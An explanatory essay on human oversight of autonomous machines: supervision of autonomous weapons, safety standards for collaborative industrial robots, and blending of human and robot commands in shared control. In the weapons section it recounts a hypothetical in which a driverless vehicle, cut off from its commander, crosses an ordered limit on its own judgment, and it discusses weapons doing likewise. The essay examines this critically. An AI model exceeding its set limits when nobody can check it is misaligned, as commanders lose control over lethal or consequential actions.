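Trust is still rated "no" because the machine can't trust anyone in return. But training and certification can give the commander confidence in the machine, which Hepworth and colleagues think may be enough.

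Four of the six ratings went up, partly because of recent progress in AI and partly because of a story the researchers wrote themselves. In the story, an explosion leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defenses rule out a helicopter, so the commander puts him on a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered track with a moderate risk of detection. The commander verbally orders it to put concealment before speed, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle gives a back brief and sets off.

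Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down and reports that this adds 2 or 3 percent to the travel time. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. It infers that the commander wanted the soldier alive, hidden and not delayed, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

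For an ambulance, this is plainly the right choice. But the vehicle relaxed one of its limits when nobody could check its reasoning. Strictly, the order only required it to notify the commander, but Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as going beyond its limit. A weapon built the same way might fail to find a missile launcher inside its search area, fail to reach its commander, and search slightly beyond the area because its purpose was to destroy the launcher.

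Deveraux reads US policy as ruling this out. If a weapon can't finish within its limits, it may not carry on under some broader intent. It has to get new guidance from a person, return to base or destroy itself. He admits this is a burden for units with poor communications, which are the most likely to want such weapons.

People who want to set limits in advance disagree about what a limit is. Deveraux's weapon stops at the limit, while the vehicle in the story can cross it when the purpose outweighs it. The second approach is closer to real mission command, but the first is much easier to defend for weapons. A story can't show that a machine would interpret a lethal order sensibly, because its writers choose the ending. Hepworth and colleagues also say that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only on the human side and that nobody has defined it for the machine, so the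 "yes" in the second row of the table looks premature.

### Weapons that nobody could recall

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the public debate expects more supervision than soldiers have ever had. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that fighters have launched weapons they couldn't call back since "the sling and stone". Data links have only recently let anyone redirect or abort a weapon in flight. A cruise missile may fly for hours, so the people who launch it must rely on what they know about the target and its surroundings, without a live view.

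The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, works in a similar way. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer writing in Providence, explains that the pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a successor that recognizes its target with a computer-vision algorithm. A commander still authorizes the use of force and an operator still launches the missile, so he thinks the human judgment is the same and only the seeker is more advanced. He would apply the same reasoning to uncrewed aircraft sent to destroy enemy bombers, but he is more doubtful about a tank, because situations and targets vary so much in ground combat.

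Historically, responsible use of a weapon has never depended on being able to recall it. But choosing a target in advance is different from letting a machine choose one. A thrown stone can hit the wrong person, but it can't select a new target because that person looks more like the enemy. Scharre and Horowitz draw this distinction themselves. The person who fires a homing missile knows which aircraft or group of aircraft it should hit, and uses tactics and timing to make sure that nothing else is in view when the seeker switches on. The person who launches a weapon to search a wide area knows only what class of target it will attack.

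Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that has targeted radar emitters since the 1990s, is the best-known weapon of the second kind. According to CEPA, a think tank, it can circle over an area for up to nine hours and attack a radar without human supervision. It can't learn or change its own rules. The area is wide and the time is long, so nearly all the safety comes from the target type. Hardly anything civilian emits the signal of an air-defense radar.

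That still doesn't account for what is next to the radar. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that an ordinary radar-guided missile would hit a radar even if it were on top of a school or a hospital. He regards this as the accepted state of affairs since the 1980s, and far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. But the pilot who fires such a missile has a particular radar in mind and can ask what is around it. Whoever launches a Harpy has to answer that question for every place in the search area where a radar might switch on in the next nine hours.

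Armies have been slow to copy Harpy. CNAS (2014) found it curious that many countries had built their own automatic defenses for vehicles, while Harpy was still the only weapon of its kind in use. Deveraux, drawing on Scharre's later work, attributes this mostly to cost. Commanders hesitated to spend an expensive missile on searching for a target when they didn't know where it was. Cheap drones remove that reason to hesitate, so past restraint may not be much of a guide to what armies will do next.

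### The formation that scattered

One decision to attack can cover a large area, as in a case from Just Security where a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The scouts' report is 20 minutes old. In that time a tank driving at 30 kilometers per hour can travel 10 kilometers, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometers. The CBU-105, at best, attacks vehicles in an area about 460 by 150 meters. Because the circle grows with the square of the delay, a report five minutes old would leave only about 20 square kilometers to search.

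Work's paper partly supports using the swarm. He argues that once a person approves an attack on a specific group, the weapon may destroy any target in that group. Tanks don't leave a formation just by driving apart, so a tank that has moved 300 meters into trees is still one the brigade chose.

Those tanks are hard to identify once they scatter. While they stood together, any tank in that field belonged to the formation. Afterward, a drone's camera may recognize the model of tank but probably not the unit. If the drones attack every tank of that model within 10 kilometers, they exceed their orders and might hit a tank from a different unit that is trying to surrender. A scout drone that had followed each tank from the start would solve this problem.

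It wouldn't solve the problem of where the tanks have gone. The brigade judged the danger to civilians in an open field, but tanks that need cover may well park beside houses. Even if a tank certainly belonged to the formation, nobody has assessed the danger to civilians where it is now.

The original decision therefore covers a single tank only if the drones can determine that it came from the formation and the commander considered the kind of place where it is now hiding. Otherwise the swarm should request new orders or turn back. A commander who expects the tanks to scatter could make a different decision at the outset. For example, the commander could check the area for villages and other units, then allow attacks on any tank of that model within 3 kilometers for 15 minutes. That would be a human decision about scattered tanks, but it would also make the swarm an autonomous weapon system,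 because the commander would have chosen a class of target rather than a particular group.

### A subordinate who can't refuse

Mission command works among people partly because a subordinate can question an order. Air University's *Mission Command* describes the worry that handing decisions to AI removes an ethical check, since human subordinates can refuse unethical orders. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a machine should also refuse some orders, such as plainly unlawful ones. Engineers can build in some refusals, such as a ban on firing near hospitals, but these are also limits set in advance and cover only what somebody foresaw, while a lieutenant can refuse an order that nobody had thought to forbid.

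Schneider asked Horowitz what the legal rules are worth if leaders give unlawful orders and nobody enforces the law. Horowitz replied that the problem would then be whether the Pentagon follows the law, not AI. This seems to dismiss AI's role too quickly. Unlawful orders predate AI, but they have always depended on people willing to obey, and a machine that can't refuse makes them easier to carry out.

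The threat of punishment also can't deter a drone, as it can a lieutenant who knows that ignoring the limits could lead to a court-martial. Deveraux argues that responsibility stays with the people who planned and launched the mission. He wants units to investigate every unintended attack and share the findings through a database, as the armed forces do for aviation accidents. That would help the next commander set better limits, but there would still be nobody at the scene who might hesitate.

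Whether a machine removes people who could object to an order depends on what it replaces. An army that sends a drone instead of a patrol loses several such people, but it loses none if the drone replaces an artillery shell.

### When the world changes after launch

Limits that were sensible when a commander set them may be wrong an hour later, because a ceasefire has begun or refugees have taken the road through the target area. The machine can then stay within every limit and still do something its commander would have forbidden. The danger can be greater when both sides use such machines. *The Autonomous Battlefield* warns that if one side's systems attack at machine speed and the other side's respond in kind, the exchange could escalate within minutes without either commander intending it.

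Supporters reply that the limits should be tight enough that little can change within them. In an example that Deveraux quotes, the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 described a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. Attacking anything inside would be much like shelling the complex with artillery. Short time windows help in the same way. A CBU-105's warheads need only a few seconds, which is too short for much to change.

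This is a good reply for those weapons, but militaries want the approach largely for long searches over wide areas. Deveraux imagines weapons that wait deep in enemy territory and look for command posts, which they might recognize as tents with heavy radio emissions. A field hospital or an aid agency's camp could fit that description too. Limits tight enough to prevent such mistakes might also stop the weapon from finding the command post.

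The other reply is testing. Horowitz argues that armed forces have strong reasons to insist on reliable weapons because their soldiers' lives depend on them, and that they should field a system only if it is at least as good as existing weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns against making deep cuts to the Pentagon's capacity for testing, which it thinks could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI at all. Good tests can measure how often a weapon mistakes a truck for a tank and whether it stays inside its area, but they can't establish how many trucks will be on the road on the day it is used, or whether the war will have ended by the time it arrives.

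Keeping a radio link for as long as possible would deal with some late changes, and *The Autonomous Battlefield* expects people to monitor these missions and abort them while the link holds. According to Work, a link could also have solved LOCAAS's problem, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack. A commander who expects jamming has to choose limits that would still be acceptable if nobody could contact the weapon again.

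## How collaborative robots protect people without relying on their attention

Engineers who put robots next to people plan as if the workers won't be paying attention. Someone who loads parts beside a robot arm all day will look away, get tired and reach across its path without thinking. The engineers' view is that such lapses shouldn't lead to an injury.

Fences are the oldest way to protect workers from robots. The American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025* traces industrial robots back to the Unimate, an arm that could handle parts of up to 500 pounds and went to work in a General Motors die-casting factory. As robots spread, factories almost always used fences and warning signs to keep them away from production workers, according to IndustryWeek's *Here Come the Cobots*. A fence protects workers even when they aren't paying attention, but it also prevents them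 from steadying a part while the robot moves it, or doing the fiddly work while the robot does the heavy work.

### A robot that couldn't move by itself

The first machines called cobots needed no safety fence because they could not move on their own. *"Cobots" work with people* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996) described a device with a handle and a single wheel that rolled on a flat surface. A motor could steer the wheel, but the device moved only when a person pushed the handle.

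The computer steered the device while a person pushed it. In open space, it measured the force on the handle and turned the wheel to match, so the device felt like furniture on casters. When the wheel reached a boundary set in software, the computer turned it parallel to the boundary. The person could keep pushing, but the device slid along the boundary as if against a hard, smooth wall. A three-wheeled version could also brake by pointing its wheels in conflicting directions.

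The two engineers had jobs like car assembly in mind, where a robot strong enough to be useful would be too dangerous to touch. They wrote that "no amount of malevolent steering" by the computer could make the cobot move. If the worker let go and walked away, it had no way to start up again. (A heavy load that was already rolling could presumably still bump into someone.)

Later cobots supplied a little force of their own. Colgate recalled in Northwestern University's *Twenty Years Later Cobots Co-opt Assembly Lines* (2016) that he and his colleagues had considered powerful motors and "decided it was too dangerous". Stanley Works eventually bought their company, and the word "cobot" came to mean almost any robot that works near people. Most of those robots have motors in every joint and can start moving while the worker is looking elsewhere, so engineers have to limit what the motors do.

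### Four ways to share a workspace

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with four modes for doing this.

With a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters the shared area, and the safety system makes sure it stays still while they are there. A worker can load a part into a motionless gripper, leave, and let the robot carry on.

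In hand guiding, the worker steers the robot's arm by hand, which requires attention. But engineers can add a switch that the worker has to keep holding, so that letting go stops the robot.

With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops before they can reach it.

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people while it is moving, provided its speed and force are low enough to keep the contact within limits based on the onset of pain. Most people picture this mode when they think of a cobot.

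An integrator, the firm or team that turns a bare robot arm into a working installation, can combine modes, for example by having a robot run fast while nobody is near and slow to a contact-safe speed when someone comes close. The integrator also chooses the sensors. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says in Tech Briefs' *Sound Off How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators* that the safety standards don't specify how a robot should detect people. One of his installations used laser scanners at ankle height.

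In all four modes, the machine stays within its limits even if the person does nothing. The default reliability ratings in the current standard fit this approach. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of international robot-safety committees, lists a stricter default for the protective stop, which the safety system triggers by itself, than for the emergency stop, which depends on somebody pressing a button.

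### Why the application is collaborative and the robot isn't

That standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers what people build with it. The revision absorbed an older specification, ISO/TS 15066. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the specification's contact limits went unchanged into an annex of Part 2. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group behind the revision and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots, expects the specification to become a standard of its own (Nelson Shea, 2025, *Warning! Explicit Content*).

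The new Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot", as Packaging News' *What's in a name* points out. Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the robot, its tool, its program, the parts it handles and its intended use. According to Zanella and colleagues, the wording changed because people believed that cobots were safe by design and then failed to add the protection that a particular job needed.

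Conversely, a member of the ISO group wrote in ELE Times that any robot can work in a collaborative application with the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner. A large welding robot that reliably stops before anyone can reach it may be safer to work near than a small, rounded arm carrying a knife.

The revision does treat some robots as safer than others. It creates a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, with lighter requirements for their control systems. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall outside this class.

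### How far away the robot has to stop

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator has to work out how close a person may come before the robot must already be braking. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second while the robot's hand moves toward them at 1 meter per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The sensing margins in the last two rows are invented but plausible.

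| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot moves while braking steadily | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.15 m |
| Zd + Zr | Uncertainty about where the person and the robot are | 0.05 m |
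| Sp | Total separation | 1.09 m |

Most of the distance allows for the person's movement towards the robot. The calculation assumes the person will not notice it, slow down or step aside, so the protection does not rely on their attention.

A faster robot must keep a greater distance from people. If the robot moves at 2 meters per second instead of 1 and brakes just as hard, it needs 0.6 seconds to brake to a stop. Before it stops, the person walks 1.12 meters, and the robot covers 0.20 meters while reacting and 0.60 while braking. Without the sensing margins, doubling the speed more than doubles the total distance, from 0.89 to 1.92 meters.

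The safety distance also depends heavily on the reaction time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 0.236 meters for a UR10e, a common cobot, before adding the sensor's margins. The example uses a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the robot's controller, and has the arm stop from 5 meters per second within 5 centimeters. This looks too optimistic, because an arm that slowed steadily over its stated stopping time of 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimeters. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety distance of 1.744 meters in a working factory cell, where the reaction time has to include the laser scanner, the control computer and the brakes.

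The walking speed of 1.6 meters per second is also a convention. For distances under half a meter, integrators use 2.0 meters per second, presumably because people can reach out a hand faster than they can walk. Neither figure accounts for someone running. At 3 meters per second, a person would cover 1.2 meters in the 0.4 seconds of the example, 56 centimeters more than the table allows, and could reach the robot before it stopped.

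### How fast the robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting needs a different calculation, because contact can happen at any time. Engineers treat the body part as a spring with a weight behind it. When the robot hits it, the flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, which is when the force is greatest.

The energy that goes into the flesh is ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed of the robot relative to the person and *μ* is the reduced mass of the two. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

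*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/(mass of the body part) + 1/(mass of the robot)

Both masses are "effective" masses, meaning the part of the body or robot that actually takes part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light research and factory arm, Zanella and colleagues get 5.545 kilograms with no tool or load. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reprint the specification's values for the body. Together they give these speeds:

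| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for lasting contact | 140 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass with the Panda | 0.54 kg | 4.87 kg |
| Permitted speed at the 140 N limit | 0.69 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Permitted speed for a brief knock (limit doubled to 280 N) | 1.39 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Permitted speed at 140 N if the body part can't move away | 0.22 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

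The robot is allowed to hit a free hand at a higher speed than a chest, even though the force limit is the same and the hand is three times as stiff. A free hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside before much energy goes into the flesh, whereas the chest stays in place because most of the body's mass is behind it.

A hand resting on a table can't be knocked aside, so its mass in the formula is effectively infinite and the reduced mass becomes the full mass of the robot. The permitted speed for the hand then falls by more than two-thirds, while the speed for the chest hardly changes. This matters a lot because a worker's hands are usually close to tables, fixtures and parts that they could be trapped against.

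Zanella and colleagues criticize ISO/TS 15066 on this point. The specification uses the lower force limit for trapped body parts but doesn't change the mass in the formula, which would permit a speed of 0.69 meters per second for the hand listed in the table instead of 0.22. They conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk, especially for hands, arms and the neck.

The specification's definitions were also confusing. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found in their paper *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification first defines lasting contact by whether the body part is trapped, and later also by how long the force continues. Many cobots back off as soon as they detect a collision. If one of them pins a hand to a table for a tenth of a second, the hand is trapped but the contact is brief. An integrator who treats this as an ordinary brief knock gets a maximum speed of 1.39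 meters per second for the Panda, while one who keeps the limit for brief contact but treats the hand as immovable gets 0.43, and both could claim to be following the specification. IBF Solutions' summary of the 2025 standard sorts contacts by whether the person is clamped, which would put the pinned hand in the stricter category.

If the robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, the integrator has to plan for the worst case, usually a hit to the face. Zanella and colleagues put the speed limit for the Panda at about 0.15 meters per second for a brief contact and 0.10 if the head could be trapped. Even the standard's reduced-speed setting, capped at 0.25 meters per second, would be too fast by that calculation.

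### Where the pain limits come from

The limits are based on pain because pain usually starts well before injury. Much of the data came from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Other values came from earlier recommendations by German accident insurers.

In one such test, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026, *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*) strapped down each volunteer's arm and pressed a small aluminum block against it. The experimenter turned a crank to raise the force by about 5 newtons per second until the volunteer flipped a switch at the first slight pain. The force at that moment counted as the pain threshold. Members of the same group had earlier found that it takes about three times as much force to start an injury as to cause slight pain at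 the skin.

This method has weaknesses. People differ in what they call pain, and the force keeps rising in the moment they take to flip the switch. The pressing is also slow, whereas a collision is sudden. ISO/TS 15066 therefore doubles the limits for brief contact everywhere except the head, on the grounds that tissue tolerates a short load better.

The results also vary a lot. Just above the elbow, Lucas and colleagues measured an average threshold of 64 newtons with a block 14 millimeters wide, 20 newtons with a smaller one and, oddly, only 32 newtons with a larger one. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for the upper arm and elbow is 150 newtons. The study had only 11 volunteers, all men, and used blocks much smaller than a robot's arm, so it can't overturn the limit, but it suggests that contact within the limit could hurt some people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*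 tested 37 people with sudden impacts and also found thresholds considerably different from those in other studies, because the contact conditions differed.

The three-to-one margin between pain and injury matters more here than the exact threshold. If a limit is set 50 percent too high, some workers will get an unpleasant knock, but few should be seriously hurt, as long as what hits them is blunt.

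### What a sharp tool does to the limits

A force of 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, is uncomfortable when spread over the palm of a hand. The same force produces a pressure of 3,500 newtons per square centimeter when concentrated on a 2-by-2-millimeter corner of a metal sheet. Zanella and colleagues associate pressures above about 1,000 newtons per square centimeter with a needle.

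A robot holding a sharp tool can stab someone while staying within its force limit. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and instructs integrators to avoid sharp contact altogether. Limiting pressure as well as force helps with moderately sharp edges. The permitted speed is then proportional to the contact area, so for a blade or a drill bit it is too low to be useful.

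The integrator then has to protect people in some other way, such as with a guard that covers the blade until it touches the workpiece, scanners that stop the robot before anyone gets within reach, or sometimes a fence. The US workplace-safety agency OSHA warns in its manual for inspectors that harmless-looking robots with payloads as low as 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

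Sharp tools expose a serious limitation of force limiting, but they are a much weaker objection to the industrial view as a whole, because covered blades and fences also protect people who aren't paying attention. Somebody has to think about the whole job before the robot starts, because its force sensors can't distinguish a sharp tool from a soft one.

### Who decides what

Four parties divide that work between them.

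The manufacturer decides what the arm can do and which safety functions it has. Part 1 of ISO 10218 now requires more than 20 such functions, up from a few in 2011. But the manufacturer usually doesn't know whether a customer will use the arm to pack cushions or trim sheet metal.

The integrator makes most of the decisions that determine whether a person gets hurt. It chooses the tool, program, layout, sensors and mode, assesses the risks, and calculates distances and speeds. Part 2 also requires it to provide a manual that explains what the installation is for, how far the robot can move and what training people need.

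The employer decides whether to use the robot, trains the workers and must keep the installation within its intended use. OSHA's guidance makes the manufacturer, the integrator and the employer responsible for safety, and the agency may use the guidance as a basis for citations, according to the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*.

An employer can also be the integrator without realizing it. Nelson Shea points out that many companies buy the equipment, put it together themselves and wrongly assume that Part 2 doesn't apply to them. Its requirements apply to whoever does the integration. By the same reasoning, a maintenance team that replaces a rubber gripper with a steel one has done a small piece of integration. The old speed calculation no longer holds, even though the arm moves exactly as before.

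Workers have the least say in how the robot operates. They follow their training, guide the arm by hand if the job calls for it and can press the emergency stop, but they don't set the speeds or distances. Yet they are often the first to see that a new part has a sharp edge or that people have started taking a shortcut past the robot. As in the process plants that Bainbridge described, the people who know the machine's current state don't have authority over it. Under the industrial view, workers don't have to react in time, but their safety still depends on someone listening when they report a change.

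### What slow robots cost

Suppose a job consists of 6 seconds of fixed work and two arm movements of 0.8 meters each. At 0.4 meters per second, the speed limit for lasting contact with the chest, each movement takes 2 seconds and the cycle takes 10 seconds. At 1 meter per second, the cycle takes 7.6 seconds. Over eight hours, the slower robot makes 2,880 parts and the faster one nearly 3,800.

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 75 percent said that safety standards limit what cobots can achieve. Some of the lost performance does not make anyone safer. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most force-limiting methods assume that contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when the nearest person is across the room.

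Padding a robot can restore some of the speed lost to safety limits. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured the impacts of cobots with and without a padded, touch-sensitive cover. Where the robot could clamp a body part, the ISO/TS 15066 formula allowed 0.13 meters per second. With the cover connected to the robot's emergency-stop circuit, the measured forces stayed within the limits at speeds of up to 0.45 meters per second.

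Another way to size the protective zone is to record where people walk. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passersby repeatedly step into it and trigger protective stops. A smaller zone avoids those stops but forces the robot to move more slowly. Bajrami and colleagues put a camera in two working factory cells for several shifts and used software to separate people working at the robot from people passing by. They then replayed the recorded movements against different zones and counted how many stops each zone would have caused. In one cell, the results supported cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 meters. Across the two cells, productivity rose by 9 percent on average.

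The study covered only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private. Companies' reluctance to change a safety setup that had already passed its acceptance test also hampered the study. Any change means a new risk assessment, so some of the lost output comes from paperwork and caution rather than from the limits themselves.

Bricher and Müller went further and used the camera to control the robot's speed. Their software recognizes individual body parts and slows the robot according to which one is closest. This cut the time for a screwdriving task by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment, although they stress that their work is a feasibility study and not a certified safety system.

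Mistakes by the two cameras have very different consequences. In the factory cells, the camera only suggested changes to the zone, which a safety engineer checked before anyone made them, and the laser scanner went on protecting people as before. If Bricher and Müller's software fails to recognize a hand, the robot may hit it at full speed. Workers beside such a robot still wouldn't have to watch it, but their safety would depend on the software recognizing them every time.

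## Blending human and robot commands moment by moment

The earliest cobots split a single movement between the worker, who pushed the handle, and the computer, which steered the wheel. People who favor shared control want to do the same with robots that have their own motors. They don't think one party has to be in charge of a movement. Software estimates what the person is trying to do, and the robot contributes more as the estimate becomes more certain.

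Blending commands suits jobs where people know what they want to do but struggle to do it through the controls. A robot's hand can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, while a joystick usually handles only two or three of these at a time. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, trace the idea to 1963, when the engineer Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Shared control also keeps the person involved in the task, which might prevent the loss of awareness that supervisors suffer.

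### From a joystick to a movement

Suppose an operator with a joystick wants a robot arm to pick up one of two objects on a table, a bottle or a box. The system repeats the same cycle many times a second.

Blending starts with reading the operator's input, which usually comes from a joystick or handle but can include gaze direction or electrical signals from the muscles or brain. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, warn that signals from the body are noisy and vary a lot between people and within the same person.

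The software then infers the operator's goal. The simplest method picks the object nearest to the robot's hand, but the path so far is often a better clue. Suppose the hand has moved 30 centimeters in a straight line and is now 10 centimeters from a bottle and 30 from a box. The bottle was only 25 centimeters from the starting point, so reaching it by this route would mean a detour of 15 centimeters. The box was 58 centimeters from the starting point, so the detour would be only 2 centimeters, and the operator is probably reaching for the box.

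The software can turn detours into probabilities by making each goal's probability proportional to *e*^(−detour). If 10 centimeters of detour counts as one unit and both objects were equally likely at the start, the box gets 79 percent and the bottle 21. Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two methods on recordings of eight people steering an arm, and the method that used the path identified the right object significantly more of the time. That method has trouble telling two objects apart when one stands behind the other, because the same path leads to both.

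Next, the software computes the robot's own command. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, used a simple command that moves the hand straight toward the object at up to 10 centimeters per second.

Then comes arbitration between the two commands. The best-known rule is a weighted average, which Dragan and Srinivasa developed further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

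*u* = (1 − *α*) × *u*_human + *α* × *u*_robot

Here *u* is the command the arm carries out, and *α* is the robot's share, from 0 when the person steers alone to 1 when the robot does.

Finally, the operator gets feedback, by watching the arm, reading a display or feeling a force through the handle, and adjusts the next input.

The rule works well when both parties want roughly the same thing. But suppose the operator moves the arm toward the box at 0.20 meters per second, while the software has settled on the bottle and commands 0.10 meters per second in the opposite direction. If *α* is 0.6, the result is

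*u* = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × (−0.10) = 0.02 m/s

The arm moves toward the box at a tenth of the speed the operator wanted, and the robot's command doesn't bring it any closer to the bottle. If *α* were two-thirds, the arm would stop. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can always escape such a deadlock with some other command, unless the robot responds to every possible input with exactly the opposing one. That is a weak guarantee, since an operator who has to search for a command that works isn't getting much help.

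The average of the two commands can be worse than either one. If the operator steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the averaged command may send the robot straight into the post.

### How much weight the robot should get

Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish timid help, which gives the robot a small share of control even when it is confident, from aggressive help, which gives it a large share early. Their eight participants tried both. In half the tasks, the researchers made the robot guess wrong at first by telling participants to fetch the farther object while having the robot assume they wanted the nearest one.

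Aggressive help was faster on hard tasks when the robot had the right goal, and much slower when it had the wrong one. By the study's estimate, it saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. That figure is rough because there were only eight participants, but it shows how accurately a robot has to infer the goal before it should take a large share of control.

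The robot's share of control can also change continuously with the software's uncertainty. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built at Amazon for picking items out of a tote, a warehouse storage bin. It combines joystick movements with data from an eye tracker, because people tend to look at what they are about to reach for. The software counts only gazes that stay fairly still for at least a tenth of a second.

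The software measures uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when all the goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain. With six items and no clues, the operator steers alone. Once the software gives one item a probability of 90 percent and the others 2 percent each, the robot's share is about 0.73. On average, the software took 2.6 seconds to reach 90 percent.

Twenty people used an Xbox controller and a camera view to pick three items in a set order. They took 4.40 seconds per item, compared with 11.22 seconds using an older method that knew the target in advance but helped only when the robot arm got close. Another method, which weighted the items by distance, took 24.70 seconds and sometimes pulled the arm toward the wrong item when several lay close together.

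Most of the gain over the second-best method probably came from helping earlier. But participants didn't feel more in control, rating their control at 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.80 for the method that helped only near the target. The study did not include unaided steering. It also didn't test the system without the eye tracker, so it can't show how much gaze contributed.

A confident guess can still be wrong, particularly if the person wants something that isn't on the software's list. An operator reaching for a loose label at the bottom of the tote may happen to move toward one of the six items, and the software will give that item a high probability because it fits the movement better than the other five do. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes measuring how well the likeliest goal explains the person's input, and reducing the robot's share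 of control if even that goal explains it badly.

### Switching control instead of blending it

Blending lets *α* take any value between 0 and 1, while switching allows only 0 or 1. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes switching as blending with a step function, so that control jumps from one party to the other at some threshold. In the conflict over the bottle and the box, the arm would move at 0.20 meters per second one way or 0.10 the other, but never at 0.02. Switching carries out one party's command properly, but the change can be abrupt and confusing. Strictly, switching isn't shared control, since only one party steers at a time.

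A drone can fly a course halfway between the human's command and the robot's. But some actions, such as releasing a bomb, are all or nothing, so control has to switch between the two.

Blending also requires constant human input, which is tiring and makes it hard to look after several machines. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) therefore proposes a switching method called Flip-Team. The human is on the loop while an autonomous controller runs the machine.

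Flip-Team doesn't assume that people will always override when they should. It gives an override a probability *p*, which might be high for an alert operator and low for one who is tired or trusts the machine too much. Trying to take over costs *h*, which stands for the effort of shifting attention and the risk of the changeover. If the rest of the task would cost *D* less with the person in control, trying is worthwhile when

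*p* × *D* > *h*

When *h* is 0.3 and *D* is 0.5, an operator with a *p* of 0.7 should try, because the expected saving of 0.35 is greater than *h*. If *p* is 0.4, the expected saving falls to 0.2, so trying isn't worthwhile.

The machine can also ask the person to take over. That makes the transfer certain but adds a cost of its own, *a*. It beats relying on the person's initiative when (1 − *p*) × *D* is greater than *a*. Together, the two conditions mean that an override on the person's own initiative can be the best option only if

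*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *a*)

When *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If an operator falls below it, Banik and Hovakimyan recommend alerting the operator or making it easier to take over.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a set height. The cost combines flying errors, control effort and changes of control, averaged over 1,000 runs:

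| Strategy | Total cost | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 56% |
| Human control throughout | 43.2 | 100% |
| Autonomous control throughout | 45.6 | 0% |
| Human control whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 41% |

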